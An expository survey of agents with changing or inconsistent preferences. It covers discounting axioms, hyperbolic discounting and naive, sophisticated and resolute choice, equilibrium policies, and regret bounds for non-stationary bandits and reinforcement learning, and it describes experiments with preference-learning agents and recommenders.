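Bowling and colleagues use a condition they call temporal γ-indifference, which also covers discounting. It requires that putting the same step t before any two futures multiplies the difference in their utility by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, that depends on the step but not on the futures. A discounted sum of rewards, each depending only on the latest step, can represent the agent's preferences if and only if they satisfy this condition and the four older ones.

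The proof covers worlds with hidden states as well as MDPs. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) notes that the proof relies on assumptions about what a goal is, and that researchers have yet to explore the alternatives fully. For example, it assumes that a goal is a ranking of histories and lotteries over them.

A forager may prefer nuts the day after eating berries, and berries the day after eating nuts. If the state contains only the layout of its environment, these preferences are not memoryless, because they also depend on what the forager ate yesterday. Adding yesterday's meal to the state makes them depend on the state alone.

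Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, keeps the four older conditions and adds dynamic consistency, which requires the agent's ranking today of plans for tomorrow to match the ranking it will have tomorrow. Two milder axioms require the agent to ignore policy differences that never affect what happens and to give the far future little weight. Utility is again a reward plus future utility times a multiplier, which may depend on the state and action and may sometimes exceed 1.

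Pitis gives an example that needs this extra freedom. An agent walks forever along a cliff with three paths. Staying on the high path is worth 50, the middle path 0, and the low path 100. The agent can jump down a level but can't climb back. These values, along with sensible ones for routes that jump down, satisfy all the axioms. But an MDP with a fixed discount factor of 0.9 that gives the best routes their correct values assigns −30 to staying high and −20 to staying in the middle, which reverses their order. Every other fixed discount factor below 1 also gets the order wrong.

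Pitis also proves that, for any such discount factor, some standard MDP assigns the best policy its correct value and assigns incorrect values only to worse policies. This helps little when an agent's memory is too small for the best policy, because the agent must then choose among policies whose values may be wrong.

### Objectives with different discount rates

Dynamic consistency is harder to achieve when an agent has several objectives. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) describes a procrastinator who chooses every day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5 because the agent cares mostly about playing now. A day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. The value of a plan is the sum of its discounted totals for work and play.

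| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work forever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same numbers, so it plays again. It ends up following the worst plan in the table, although neither objective is unreasonable and neither has changed.

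Pitis proves that the problem arises beyond this example. Suppose the combined preferences satisfy the four older conditions, and the agent is indifferent between two plans whenever each of its objectives is. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the combined value is a weighted sum of the separate values. In the example, the agent today gives tomorrow's play half its full weight and tomorrow's work nine-tenths. For tomorrow's ranking to agree with today's, tomorrow's weights on play and work must be in the ratio 0.5 to 0.9, but a reward that ignores the past keeps them at 1 to 1. The required and actual ratios match only if all the objectives have the same discount factor.

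The remedy is to let the weights depend on history. After each step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by its discount factor. On the second day, play is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and work is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the agent works, and the value of play keeps falling relative to that of work. The agent needs to remember only one extra number for each objective, not its whole history.

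An agent can stay consistent by following its first day's preferences on every later day. Pitis argues that people shouldn't be stuck with their ancestors' preferences, and proposes a compromise called historical discounting, in which old weights gradually fade and current ones replace them. In one example, the agent's tastes shift over ten days from constant play towards occasional play. If old weights never fade, the agent plays once and then works forever, a plan worth 3.20 under its first day's preferences. If old weights keep 90% of their influence at each step, it plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day. This plan is worth 3.105 under the same preferences, only 3% less. The axioms don't determine how fast old weights should fade, so the modeller has to decide.

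### Where the Bellman argument breaks down

An agent with a single objective can also have inconsistent preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes evidence that people and other animals often prefer a larger, later reward until a smaller, earlier one is near. Hyperbolic discounting is a common way to model this. In a simple version, the agent divides the value of a reward by one plus the delay in days. Suppose a forager can pick 10 ripe berries from a bush on Friday, or wait and pick 15 on Saturday.

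| Day on which the forager judges | 10 berries on Friday | 15 berries on Saturday |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday | 1.67 | 2.14 |
| Wednesday | 3.33 | 3.75 |
| Thursday | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Friday | 10.00 | 7.50 |

The forager plans to wait until Saturday, wavers on Thursday and picks the berries on Friday. This is dynamic inconsistency, in which an agent's best plan today is one it will later reject. Ordinary discounting can't produce this switch. With a discount factor of 0.9, Saturday's berries are worth 1.35 times as much as Friday's on every day of the week, because each passing day raises both values by the same proportion.

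The Bellman equation depends on that constant proportion. Let r₁, r₂ and r₃ be the rewards one, two and three days from now. The hyperbolic forager values them today at r₁/2 + r₂/3 + r₃/4. Tomorrow it will value the same rewards at r₁ + r₂/2 + r₃/3. Converting tomorrow's values to today's requires multiplying the three terms by 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, so no single γ works. The Bellman equation requires the rest of today's best plan to be the plan that will look best tomorrow, but here the plan that maximises tomorrow's sum may not maximise today's.

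Preferences are time-inconsistent only if the value of a reward depends on when or where the agent judges it. A discount factor that merely varies with the date doesn't meet this condition. In Chen and Allen's model, for example, the same factor relates Saturday's rewards to Friday's whether the forager judges them on Sunday or on Friday. Cao and Wang (2026), in *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization*, allow for inconsistency by writing the reward as f(s, j, a; t, i), where the agent takes action a at time s in state j but evaluates it from time t and state i. A forager that judges every future meal by the taste it has now fits this form, with the taste as part of i.

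An enlarged state can record which of the agent's successive selves is making the decisions, but those selves still disagree. The agent therefore still needs a way to plan when its later self may overrule it.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

The economist Robert Strotz analysed this problem in the mid-1950s, and Peter Hammond's "potential addict" of 1976 became a standard example. The potential addict's first choice is to try a drug once and stop, their second is never to try it, and their last is to become addicted. But after trying it, they will want to continue.

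In *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, Hammond (2026) uses the story of Odysseus and the Sirens as an example of changing preferences. Sailors can take a detour and get home late, or sail near the Sirens' island and hear the singing. If they hear it, they must then choose between sailing on, which gets them home early, and staying until they die. Before they hear the Sirens, they would rather get home early than late, and late than die. Afterwards, they want to stay. Whether they get home early, get home late or die depends on which of three ways of choosing they use.

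| Chooser | Method | The sailor | The potential addict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Starts the plan that looks best now and expects to follow it | Dies on the island | Becomes addicted |
| Sophisticated | Predicts its later choices and picks the best plan it will actually follow | Gets home late | Never tries the drug |
| Resolute | Picks the best plan and sticks to it | Gets home early | Tries it once and stops |

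Naive choice is objectionable because it can lead to the outcome the agent most wanted to avoid. In the sailors' defence, Hammond's account gives them a model with only two outcomes, early and late. They made the best choice in that model, and nobody had warned them that it was incomplete. This defence doesn't apply to a procrastinator who has repeatedly broken the same plan.

A different defence is that foresight sometimes makes no difference. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* (Selden and Wei, 2015) gives conditions under which naive and sophisticated consumers with changing tastes choose the same plan. Such consumers never revise their plan, and they behave as if their tastes were fixed.

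Sophisticated choice avoids disaster, but the agent may give up a lot. The sailor takes the detour only because of what it would want later. In the procrastinator's case, foresight doesn't help if today's choice has no effect on later ones. Play is worth 0.5 today and work 0.3, so the sophisticated agent plays every day. Each day, the plan it follows is worth 1, although working every day would be worth 3.

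A sophisticated agent can respond by changing its options in advance. In Hammond's retelling, the sorceress Circe first suggests that Odysseus plug everyone's ears with wax so the ship can safely take the short route. She then suggests a better plan, in which the crew wear the wax and tie Odysseus to the mast so that he can listen. Similarly, a worker who keeps failing to save might join a pension scheme that penalises withdrawals. Such arrangements may be unavailable, and the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that they can take a lot of time, energy or money.

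An agent that uses resolute choice keeps to its earlier plan without external constraints. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended this approach in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). The summary of one chapter, *Connections*, describes resolute choice as a practical solution for agents whose way of evaluating options doesn't fit expected utility theory. Critics ask why an agent should keep to a plan that it no longer prefers. In Hammond's theory, an agent's action at any point depends on the choice it makes there, without reference to earlier intentions.

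Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle sharpens the objection. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars for intending, at midnight tonight, to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. The money arrives in the morning, so by the afternoon the person has nothing to gain by drinking.

David Gauthier and McClennen reply that being rational means deliberating in the way that serves one best. Someone who sticks to good plans can form the intention to drink the toxin and get the million, which someone who reconsiders at every step can't do. Gauthier and McClennen therefore consider drinking the toxin rational, a conclusion some philosophers find completely implausible.

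Michael Bratman's argument is easier to accept. He holds that agents have a general reason to stick to their plans, and should normally avoid changes they will later regret. This gives them a reason to resist a passing temptation, such as spending their retirement savings, because they will probably regret giving in. It gives them less reason to keep a plan after a lasting change in values. A forager that has come to prefer nuts won't regret abandoning its plan to eat berries.

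Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that people need a plan even when they face temptation. Someone surfing the web instead of writing a memo only needs to stop early enough to finish the memo, without having set a stopping time in advance.

John Hey and Gianna Lotito ran an experiment that recorded both decisions and evaluations to find out which kind of chooser people are. In *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, they report that most subjects were naive or resolute, with slightly more naive than resolute, and that very few were sophisticated. Recent mathematical work nevertheless concentrates on the sophisticated chooser, partly because its behaviour has a precise definition.

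### Computing a policy that the agent will follow

Strotz's idea was to treat the agent at different times as different players in a game. *Here, there and everywhere* (2026) extends this approach to preferences that depend on the state as well as the date. A policy π is an equilibrium if no player can do better by changing its own action while all the later players follow π. In Cao and Wang's model, this means that

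$$J^{a\otimes\pi}(t,i) \le J^{\pi}(t,i) \quad\text{for every action } a, \text{ time } t \text{ and state } i$$

J is the expected total reward as judged at time t in state i, and a ⊗ π means taking action a once and then following π. In a standard discounted MDP, any policy that passes this test is optimal. With inconsistent preferences, an equilibrium may be a bad policy that the agent has no reason to change at any one time step alone. For example, playing every day is an equilibrium for the procrastinator.

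The procrastinator can sustain a better equilibrium by remembering only whether it has ever played. It needs no commitment device or unusual willpower. Suppose it works as long as it has never played, and plays forever if it slips once. Working today has a value of 3, and playing today, which leads to playing forever, has a value of 1, so it chooses to work. The threat of playing forever is credible because playing every day is an equilibrium once the agent has slipped.

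Cao and Wang note that an equilibrium without randomness may not exist, even with finitely many states. This can happen, for example, when an agent deciding whether to do a chore must follow the same policy every day. Suppose the agent discounts hyperbolically, and the chore gives it a utility of −10 on the day it does the chore and 24 the day after. Doing the chore today is worth −10 + 24/2 = 2, doing it tomorrow is worth −10/2 + 24/3 = 3, and never doing it is worth 0.

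The only equilibrium with the same strategy every day is to do the chore with a probability of a little under one in five. Waiting then has an expected value of exactly 2, the same as doing the chore, so the agent is indifferent between them. Always doing the chore is not an equilibrium because today's agent would rather leave it to tomorrow's, and never doing it is not one because today's agent would rather do it than leave it undone forever.

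To prove that equilibria exist in general, Cao and Wang add a small bonus for randomness, equal to a weight λ times the entropy of the agent's choice. The best action rule is then smooth and exponential, much like the rule for a rationally inattentive agent. They show that the modified problem has an equilibrium, and that as λ shrinks to zero, some sequence of these equilibria approaches an equilibrium of the original problem. The proof allows infinitely many states and unbounded rewards, but limits how fast the rewards can grow. *Equilibrium under Time-Inconsistency* (2026) uses a vanishing bonus in the same way for problems in continuous time.

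Finding an equilibrium can be harder than proving that one exists. A natural method is policy iteration, which starts with a policy, finds the best response to it and repeats. Cao and Wang prove that this converges quickly if the agent discounts the future strongly enough. With weak discounting, they give a two-state example in which the method can alternate between two policies forever, even though the modified problem has only one equilibrium. The chore example helps explain why, because without a bonus for randomness, the best response to always doing the chore is to wait, and the best response to always waiting is to do it.

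A larger bonus makes convergence easier but moves the answer further from an equilibrium of the original problem. Cao and Wang's bound on the remaining regret includes both errors, so anyone using the method has to balance them.

It is also hard for an agent to learn an equilibrium by trial and error. *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (2026) describes progress on learning equilibria in continuous time as very limited. Cao and Wang point out that existing reinforcement learning algorithms for hyperbolic discounting mostly look for the plan that is best for the agent's first self, rather than an equilibrium. The agent's later selves may not want to follow that plan.

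## Learning while the reward function drifts

An agent can plan around a change in its preferences only if it knows how they change, and often it has to learn this while acting. Suppose the layout of the patches is fixed and fully visible, but the forager's taste flips between berries and nuts with probability 0.1 each night. The forager learns what it wants only by eating. If a meal satisfies it, it wanted that food that day, and otherwise it wanted the other.

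A forager that chooses the food that would have satisfied it yesterday succeeds on 90% of days. No rule can do better, because nothing warns the forager before its preference flips. Without feedback from its meals, it would succeed on 50% of days in the long run, whatever it chose. A forager that picks the food with the better lifetime record succeeds about 55% of the time after 100 days and 52% after 1,000, and its success rate keeps falling towards 50%.

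The lifetime record is accurate but mostly out of date. Today's taste matches yesterday's with probability 0.9, that of five days ago with probability 0.66, and that of 20 days ago with probability 0.51. A meal from 20 days ago is almost useless for predicting today's taste, yet a lifetime average gives it the same weight as yesterday's meal. An agent with drifting preferences therefore has to give older data less weight.

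### Regret against a moving target

Dynamic regret compares the agent with an alternative that takes the best action on every day, even if that action keeps changing:

$$\mathrm{DReg}(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Bigl(\max_a r_t(a)-r_t(a_t)\Bigr)$$

Here r_t(a) is the expected reward of action a on day t. Static regret, the older measure, compares the agent with the best single action for the whole period. The best fixed food earns the forager about 0.5 a day, so a forager that always eats berries has almost no static regret, even though it eats the wrong food on about half the days. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (2026) calls static regret inappropriate when the best policy may change. Dynamic regret is 0.1 a day for the forager that follows yesterday's taste and 0.5 a day for the one that always eats berries.

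How low dynamic regret can go depends on how much the rewards change. One measure is the number of switches, K. Another is the variation budget, V, which limits the total amount of change:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\max_a\,\bigl|r_{t+1}(a)-r_t(a)\bigr|\le V$$

A variation budget limits the total amount by which rewards change, so it covers both sudden and gradual changes. A single switch in preference from berries to nuts uses 1 unit of the budget, and so does an even shift from one to the other over a year. Counting switches suits rare, sudden changes, but the gradual shift would count as a new switch every day.

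*Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2014) applied the variation budget to bandits. A bandit is a decision problem with only one state, in which the agent repeatedly picks one of A actions and sees only that action's reward.

### Three ways to forget

The forager can rely on a single day's evidence because its meals are perfectly informative. When rewards are noisy, the agent has to average several of them, and choosing how far back to go involves the same trade-off as choosing a step size. An average over the last W days has a random error of about 1/√W and a staleness error of up to about W × V/T, since the rewards change by V/T a day on average. If that rate is 0.001 a day, both errors are about 0.1 with a window of 100 days. In general, the best window is about (T/V)^(2/3) days.

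The sliding-window algorithm in *Incentivized Exploration of Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (2024) first tries each action once. After that, it averages each action's rewards over a window of recent rounds, adds a bonus that is larger for actions tried less often in that window, and picks the action with the highest total. If an action goes untried for a while, its old trials drop out of the window and its bonus grows, so the agent eventually tries it again.

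A second method, used by the Rexp3 algorithm of Besbes and colleagues, is to run the bandit algorithm Exp3 for a fixed number of rounds, erase everything it has learned and start again. Exp3 gives each action a weight and usually picks actions with probability proportional to their weights, but sometimes picks one uniformly at random. It divides the reward it receives by the probability of choosing that action, to correct for trying some actions less often than others, and raises the action's weight according to the result. For two actions, 5,000 rounds and a variation budget of 3, the recommended time between restarts is about 157 rounds.

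The third method, change detection, discards data only when there is evidence of a change, whereas windows and scheduled restarts discard it even when nothing has changed. The agent compares recent rewards with those it expected from its earlier data, and starts afresh if noise is unlikely to explain the difference. But an agent sees only the rewards of the actions it takes, so it can miss a change that affects only other actions. The forager doesn't have this problem because each meal reveals its taste for both foods. If it could also develop a taste for mushrooms while enjoying berries as much as before, it could not detect the change by eating only berries.

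Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, built a general change detector called MASTER. It takes a learning algorithm that works well in a stable environment and schedules many copies of it to run for short or long periods, starting at partly random times. When runs overlap, the copy with the shortest run makes the decision and learns from the result. Short runs detect large changes quickly, while longer runs detect changes too small to show up in a few rounds.

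Each copy keeps an optimistic estimate of the best available reward. While the world is stable, this estimate is very probably at least as high as the true best reward, and the rewards the copy earns fall short of it by a margin that shrinks over time. If the rewards are higher than the estimate allows, or fall too far short of it, the world has probably changed.

### How much an agent must lose

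Besbes and colleagues proved that the worst-case dynamic regret of the best possible bandit algorithm is of the order

$$(AV)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$$

Rexp3 attains this rate up to a factor that is logarithmic in the number of actions. An example with time divided into blocks of 100 days shows why no algorithm can beat it. In each block, one action picked at random has a mean reward of 0.6 and the others have a mean reward of 0.5. An advantage of 0.1 is too small to identify reliably from 100 noisy rewards, so any agent loses something like 0.1 on a large share of days. The next block has a new best action, so the agent has to start again. These changes use up the variation budget at only about 0.001 a day, the same rate at which a 100-day window had errors of 0.1.

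With a fixed budget, regret grows more slowly than time, so the average loss per day shrinks towards zero. If the budget grows in proportion to time, so does the regret. The forager's budget grows this way because its taste changes by an average of 0.1 a day for as long as it lives. Its loss of 0.1 a day is therefore not a failure of its learning method.

In simulations with two actions and a variation budget of 3, Rexp3's regret grew roughly as T^0.70, where T is the number of rounds. This is close to the theoretical exponent of two-thirds. When the budget grew as the square root of T, the measured exponent was 0.92, compared with 0.83 in theory. The simulations ran for at most 40,000 rounds, which may be too few for the long-run rate to show.

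Change detection has a large advantage over a fixed window when changes are rare and sudden. Suppose T rounds contain L stable stretches, separated by L − 1 switches. With a fixed window of W rounds, noise adds about T/√W to the total regret, and stale data after the switches adds about LW. The best W gives a regret of about L^(1/3) T^(2/3). An agent that restarts exactly at each switch has a regret of only about √(LT). For 10 stretches in a million rounds, ignoring constants, the regret is about 21,500 with the window and 3,200 with the restarts. MASTER attains the lower rate without being given the number or timing of the switches.

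In MDPs, unlike in bandits, actions also affect the state. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, set separate variation budgets for the rewards and the transition probabilities. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does the same for episodic problems. At each step, Cheung and colleagues compare the agent with the best long-run average reward it could earn if that step's rewards and transition probabilities lasted forever. Deviation regret, by contrast, judges an agent only in the situations it reached. Summed over all steps, Cheung and colleagues' benchmark isn't exactly the best achievable total reward, but they prove that it can't fall short of that total by more than their regret bound.

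They also found that a sliding window can fail badly in an MDP. Their analysis depends on the diameter, which is the expected time the fastest policy takes to get from one state to another, for the most difficult pair of states. A window may mix data from periods with different transition probabilities, so the MDP estimated from it may not match the true MDP in any period. The estimated MDP's diameter can be about as large as the window, even if the true MDP had a small diameter in every period. Their algorithm SWUCRL2-CW avoids the problem by considering a wider range of transition probabilities than the data alone would suggest.

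Drifting transitions cause this failure. If only preferences drift, as they do for the forager, the agent can keep all its transition data and forget only its reward data. An agent that doesn't know whether the transitions or its preferences have changed can't safely do this.

The table leaves out constants, logarithms and the numbers of states and actions. B is the sum of Cheung and colleagues' two budgets.

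| Problem | Algorithm | Regret | What it must know about the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Rexp3 | V^(1/3) T^(2/3) | V |
| Bandit, or MDP in episodes | MASTER | The smaller of √(LT) and V^(1/3) T^(2/3) + √T | Nothing |
| MDP without episodes | SWUCRL2-CW | B^(1/4) T^(3/4) | B |
| MDP without episodes | BORL | B^(1/4) T^(3/4) | Nothing |
| MDP without episodes | MASTER | The smaller of √(LT) and V^(1/3) T^(2/3) + √T | L and V, or the largest diameter |

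BORL, also by Cheung and colleagues, treats the choice of window as another bandit problem and learns which settings work. MASTER can use the same technique when the diameter and the amount of change are both unknown, but this adds about T^(3/4) to its regret.

### The price of checking

Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, separated the loss due to noise from the loss due to change. Let Q be a limit on the total variance of the rewards over all rounds, counting the noisiest action in each. If the agent knows Q and V, the lowest worst-case regret, within one logarithmic factor, is

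$$\min\Bigl\{T,\; A+\sqrt{AQ}+(AQVT)^{1/3}+\sqrt{AT}\,\min(V,\sqrt{V})\Bigr\}$$

The first term, A, accounts for trying each action once, and √(AQ) accounts for averaging out noise when rewards don't drift. The third term comes from noise and drift together, and it reduces to the rate of Besbes and colleagues when Q is proportional to T. The last term, which remains even if Q is zero, is the loss from checking on actions that may have improved while the agent was taking others.

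Suppose a forager's usual food is worth exactly 0.5 a day and mushrooms are worth 0, but at some unknown time in the next 10,000 days mushrooms may rise to 1. If the forager samples mushrooms on 20 days chosen at random, it gives up 10 if nothing changes. If mushrooms do improve, it takes about 500 days to notice and loses about 250 in that time. With 100 samples, it gives up 50 if nothing changes and loses about 50 before noticing if mushrooms improve. Zhang proves that, up to constant factors, every policy faces this trade-off.

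An agent that doesn't know V therefore can't match an informed agent at every level of change. In the worst case, its regret is larger by a factor of order (T/A)^(1/4), which is about 27 for two actions and a million rounds. This is consistent with Wei and Luo, because the rates they attain without prior knowledge never fall below √T, while Zhang's informed agent can do much better than √T when noise and change are both small. It is still an open problem how an agent should schedule its checks when noise is low and it knows neither budget.

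Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Drift*, asked how much an agent should randomise its actions as its world changes. Let ξ be the distance the best policy has moved since the last round, and λ the weight the agent gives to randomness. In their simplified model, each round adds at most C₁ξ/λ + C₂λ to the bound on regret. The first part is large if the agent is too settled to follow the change, and the second is large if it is needlessly erratic. The sum is smallest when

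$$\lambda=\sqrt{C_1\,\xi/C_2}$$

so four times as much drift calls for twice as much randomness. An agent can't see ξ directly, so their method, Adaptive Entropy Scheduling, estimates it from errors in the agent's own predictions of value. Across 12 simulated tasks, it reduced the damage from drift and sped up recovery after sudden changes. Prediction errors can also be large because the agent is still learning, though, and it may then randomise more than the drift warrants.

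### When a user corrects the agent

A user's preferences can drift too. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) studies language-model agents that keep written notes on each user's preferences. An agent can ask a question before it acts, and the user can correct it afterwards.

Suppose the user's preferences switch at most K times in T rounds, and the agent is always confident enough to act without asking. Liang and colleagues prove that if the agent ignores corrections, its loss can grow in proportion to T, even when K is 1. In their proof, the right action changes once, at a random round, and nothing the agent uses to choose its actions depends on when this happens. At round t, the old action is wrong with probability t/T and the new one with probability 1 − t/T. The agent's best strategy is therefore to switch halfway through, which still gets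 about a quarter of the rounds wrong on average.

An agent that updates its notes at the first error after each switch makes at most K mistakes. This is far better than the bandit rate of √(LT), because a correction is more informative than a noisy reward. It always follows a mistake and, by assumption, reveals the right action. The forager's meals give it equally good feedback, so it also makes one mistake per switch. With a switch every ten days on average, it still makes mistakes on 10% of days.

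The argument that asking beforehand can't replace corrections depends on the agent staying confident in its notes. An agent whose model allowed for changes in preference would become less sure of its notes as they aged, and so have a reason to ask again. The agents in the experiments didn't work like this, and rarely asked about a preference once they had written it down.

Liang and colleagues tested the agents on household tasks for 40 simulated users and on shopping for 20. An agent first learned a user's preferences and then handled new requests without feedback. After the user's preferences changed, the agent went through a second round of learning and testing. The table gives the percentage of test requests that each agent got right.

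| Feedback used | Household, before the change | Household, after | Shopping, before the change | Shopping, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory of feedback | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Questions only | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Corrections only | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Both | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

In the household tasks, the agent that only asked questions did worse after the change than an agent with no memory, so its notes were now hurting its performance. In shopping, it improved after the change but stayed well behind the agents that accepted corrections. Adding questions to corrections made little difference in the household tasks after the change, and the half-point gap is within the margin of error.

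Even the best agent was wrong about 30% of the time after a change, which one wouldn't expect from the theorem. One reason is that a "switch" in the experiments changed many preferences at once. For example, a user who used to want herbal tea when drowsy now wanted an energy drink, and also wanted things stored on low shelves instead of high ones. The agent couldn't learn the new shelf preference from a correction about drinks. In the shopping task, the simulated user named only the feature that made a product unacceptable, so the agent had to infer the rest.

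Real people may also change their standards while they are giving feedback. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) used ratings from 50 people who watched agents learn three simple games. Ji and Chen suspected that people reward an agent for exploring at first and later expect it to focus on the task. In two of the games, the same person often gave very different ratings to similar behaviour. This fits their suspicion, but the plots don't show when each rating was made, so some of the inconsistency may be noise.

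Their remedy is to compare ratings only within five-second windows of ten ratings. If a person rates one move above another within that time, the first was probably better by whatever standard applied at the time. The agent learns from these comparisons and ignores the absolute scores. When the feedback was good, agents trained this way did better than those trained on the raw scores. Combining many people's judgements made the method more reliable.

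Unlike a sliding window, this method keeps old comparisons. That works if people become stricter, because they still rank the moves in the same order. If they come to want different behaviour, the old comparisons will be as misleading as the old scores.

### When the agent's choices change the preferences

The bandit and MDP results above assume drift. With induced change, there is no fixed sequence of best actions to compare the agent with, and the agent's actions affect how much the reward function varies.

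Agarwal and Brown (2024), in *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences*, analysed a recommender system that shows a user a menu of k items out of n. The user's memory v gives each item a weight according to how often and how recently the user chose it. The user picks item i from the menu with probability

$$\Pr(i)=\frac{f_i(v)}{\sum_{j\in \text{menu}} f_j(v)}$$

The recommender is given the rule for how the memory fades, but not the functions f that turn memories into preferences. Suppose each choice counts 0.9 times as much as the one after it. If a user who has always chosen berries picks nuts five times in a row, nuts then make up 41% of the memory. The memory's effective length is 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10 choices.

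The recommender's reward depends on which item the user picks. It can't simply aim for the best item every time, because the user may choose something else on the menu. If a user likes all items equally and each menu contains three, no item can account for more than a third of choices. Agarwal and Brown therefore compare the recommender with mixes of choices that it could bring about. One standard includes only mixes that are achievable whatever the user remembers, while a more demanding one includes nearly every possible mix.

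The results depend on memory length and preference type. "Smooth" preferences change only gradually as the memory changes. With "familiar" preferences, the preference for each item stays within a constant factor of that item's weight in memory, so people tend to like what they have chosen before. A long memory has an effective length of about T^c choices, where 0 < c ≤ 1 for smooth preferences and 0 < c < 1 for familiar ones.

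| | Smooth preferences | Familiar preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Long memory | Regret of order T^(1−c/4) against mixes that are always achievable | Regret of order T^(1−c/2) + T^(1/2+c/2) against nearly every mix |
| Short memory | Regret in proportion to T in the worst case, even against mixes that are always achievable | Regret of order T^(5/6) against nearly every mix, if rewards rarely change |

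When the user's memory is long, preferences change slowly enough for the recommender to measure them. It shows every item repeatedly to estimate how much the user likes each one, then relies on these estimates until the memory has shifted so far that it must measure again. With familiar preferences, it can also shift the memory on purpose by showing an item often. This works best when c is 1/2, with regret of order T^(3/4), because a shorter memory makes preferences harder to measure and a longer memory is harder to shift.

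The worst case in the table arises because a short memory can act as a record of the user's last few choices. With 100 items, there are a trillion possible sequences of six choices, and smooth preferences can still be complicated enough to require a different menu after each one, so the recommender keeps facing new sequences. The proof covers periods of up to about n^(log n) rounds, which for a large catalogue is longer than any user will keep using the system.

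The recommender also faces a computational obstacle, even if it knows the preferences exactly and its rewards never change. It might look for the highest-reward mix of choices that sustains itself, meaning that a user who remembers that mix can be led to keep choosing it. Agarwal and Brown show that even approximating the best such reward is NP-hard in general. Their proof builds preferences that encode a known hard problem, finding the largest set of points in a network with no two linked.

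Regret in this model measures only the reward the recommender loses. A recommender can have almost no regret while steering users towards tastes they would now reject, so low regret does not show that the steering is acceptable.

### Keeping a belief about preferences

An agent can treat the preference parameter as a hidden state and keep a belief about it, instead of forgetting old data. *BECON* (Bui and Huynh, 2026) does this for agents with several objectives, such as speed and low energy use. The preference ω is a list of weights on the objectives, and a budget limits the agent's cost at each step. Both drift while the rest of the environment stays fixed. The agent receives a stated preference and budget, which may be noisy, late or incomplete.

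A neural network reads the last h steps and produces its own estimate of the preference, along with a measure of its uncertainty, u. The agent then combines the estimate with the stated preference:

$$\omega^{\text{used}}=(1-\alpha)\,\omega^{\text{stated}}+\alpha\,\omega^{\text{inferred}},\qquad \alpha=\alpha_{\max}\,e^{-u}$$

When the network's uncertainty is high, α is close to zero and the agent follows the stated preference. The agent can partly override that preference when the uncertainty is low. BECON sets a separate α for each objective and handles the budget similarly.

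Let ρ be the rate at which the preference drifts. If the history is informative enough, the average error of the inferred preference is at most

$$\frac{C}{\sqrt{h}}+\frac{(h+1)\,\rho}{\sqrt{2}}$$

where C measures how noisy the evidence is. The first part shrinks as the history gets longer, and the second grows because old steps reflect old preferences. The best length is of order (C/ρ)^(2/3), so if preferences drift eight times more slowly, the agent should look back four times as far. The best sliding window for a bandit follows the same power law, with V/T as the rate of drift. A belief formed from a fixed stretch of history doesn't avoid the problem of choosing how much to forget.

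Bui and Huynh tested BECON on eight simulated control tasks with drifting preferences and budgets. Most of the tasks involved walking or running robots. BECON had the highest average reward on all eight, measured by the true preferences at each moment. On a humanoid robot it scored 4.45, while the best of three other methods scored 3.37. On a building's energy system, it led by only 7.08 to 7.03. BECON never exceeded its budget, and the other methods rarely did. It also beat them when preferences stayed fixed, so some of its lead under drift may come from better control in general.

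The history contains states, actions, costs, the reward on each objective, and the user's earlier stated preferences and budgets. In the model, the user's true preference affects neither the costs nor the separate rewards. Only the earlier statements carry information about it, and the network trains by reconstructing those statements. BECON can therefore smooth out random errors in what a user says, but it cannot tell from the history if the user consistently states the wrong preference. To detect this, the agent would need evidence that depends on the true preference, such as a complaint after it acts.

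## Telling a changed preference from a changed belief

A satisfying meal or a user's correction is direct evidence about a preference, but often an observer can see only the agent's behaviour. Suppose someone watches the forager leave its burrow each morning but can't see what the patches hold. The forager goes left on Monday and right on Tuesday. It may have wanted berries on both days and thought the patches had swapped overnight, or it may have thought the berries were still on the left but now preferred nuts.

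If the forager's beliefs are correct, it gets the food it wants on both days under either explanation, so even an observer who could see its rewards couldn't tell which one is true. A longer record doesn't help by itself, because on any given day two of the four combinations of taste and belief send the forager left and the other two send it right. If taste and belief can both change every night, 2⁷ = 128 histories of tastes and beliefs fit any week of choices.

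The observer can do better by telling the forager the layout on Wednesday and watching again. A forager that believes the message goes to the berries if it still wants them and to the nuts if its taste has changed. Its choice is strong evidence but not proof. Suppose that each night the patches swap with probability 0.1 and the forager's taste independently flips with probability 0.1. After Tuesday, the two explanations are equally likely. If the forager then chooses nuts on Wednesday, there is a 90% chance that it already wanted them on Tuesday and a 10% chance that its taste changed only after Tuesday.

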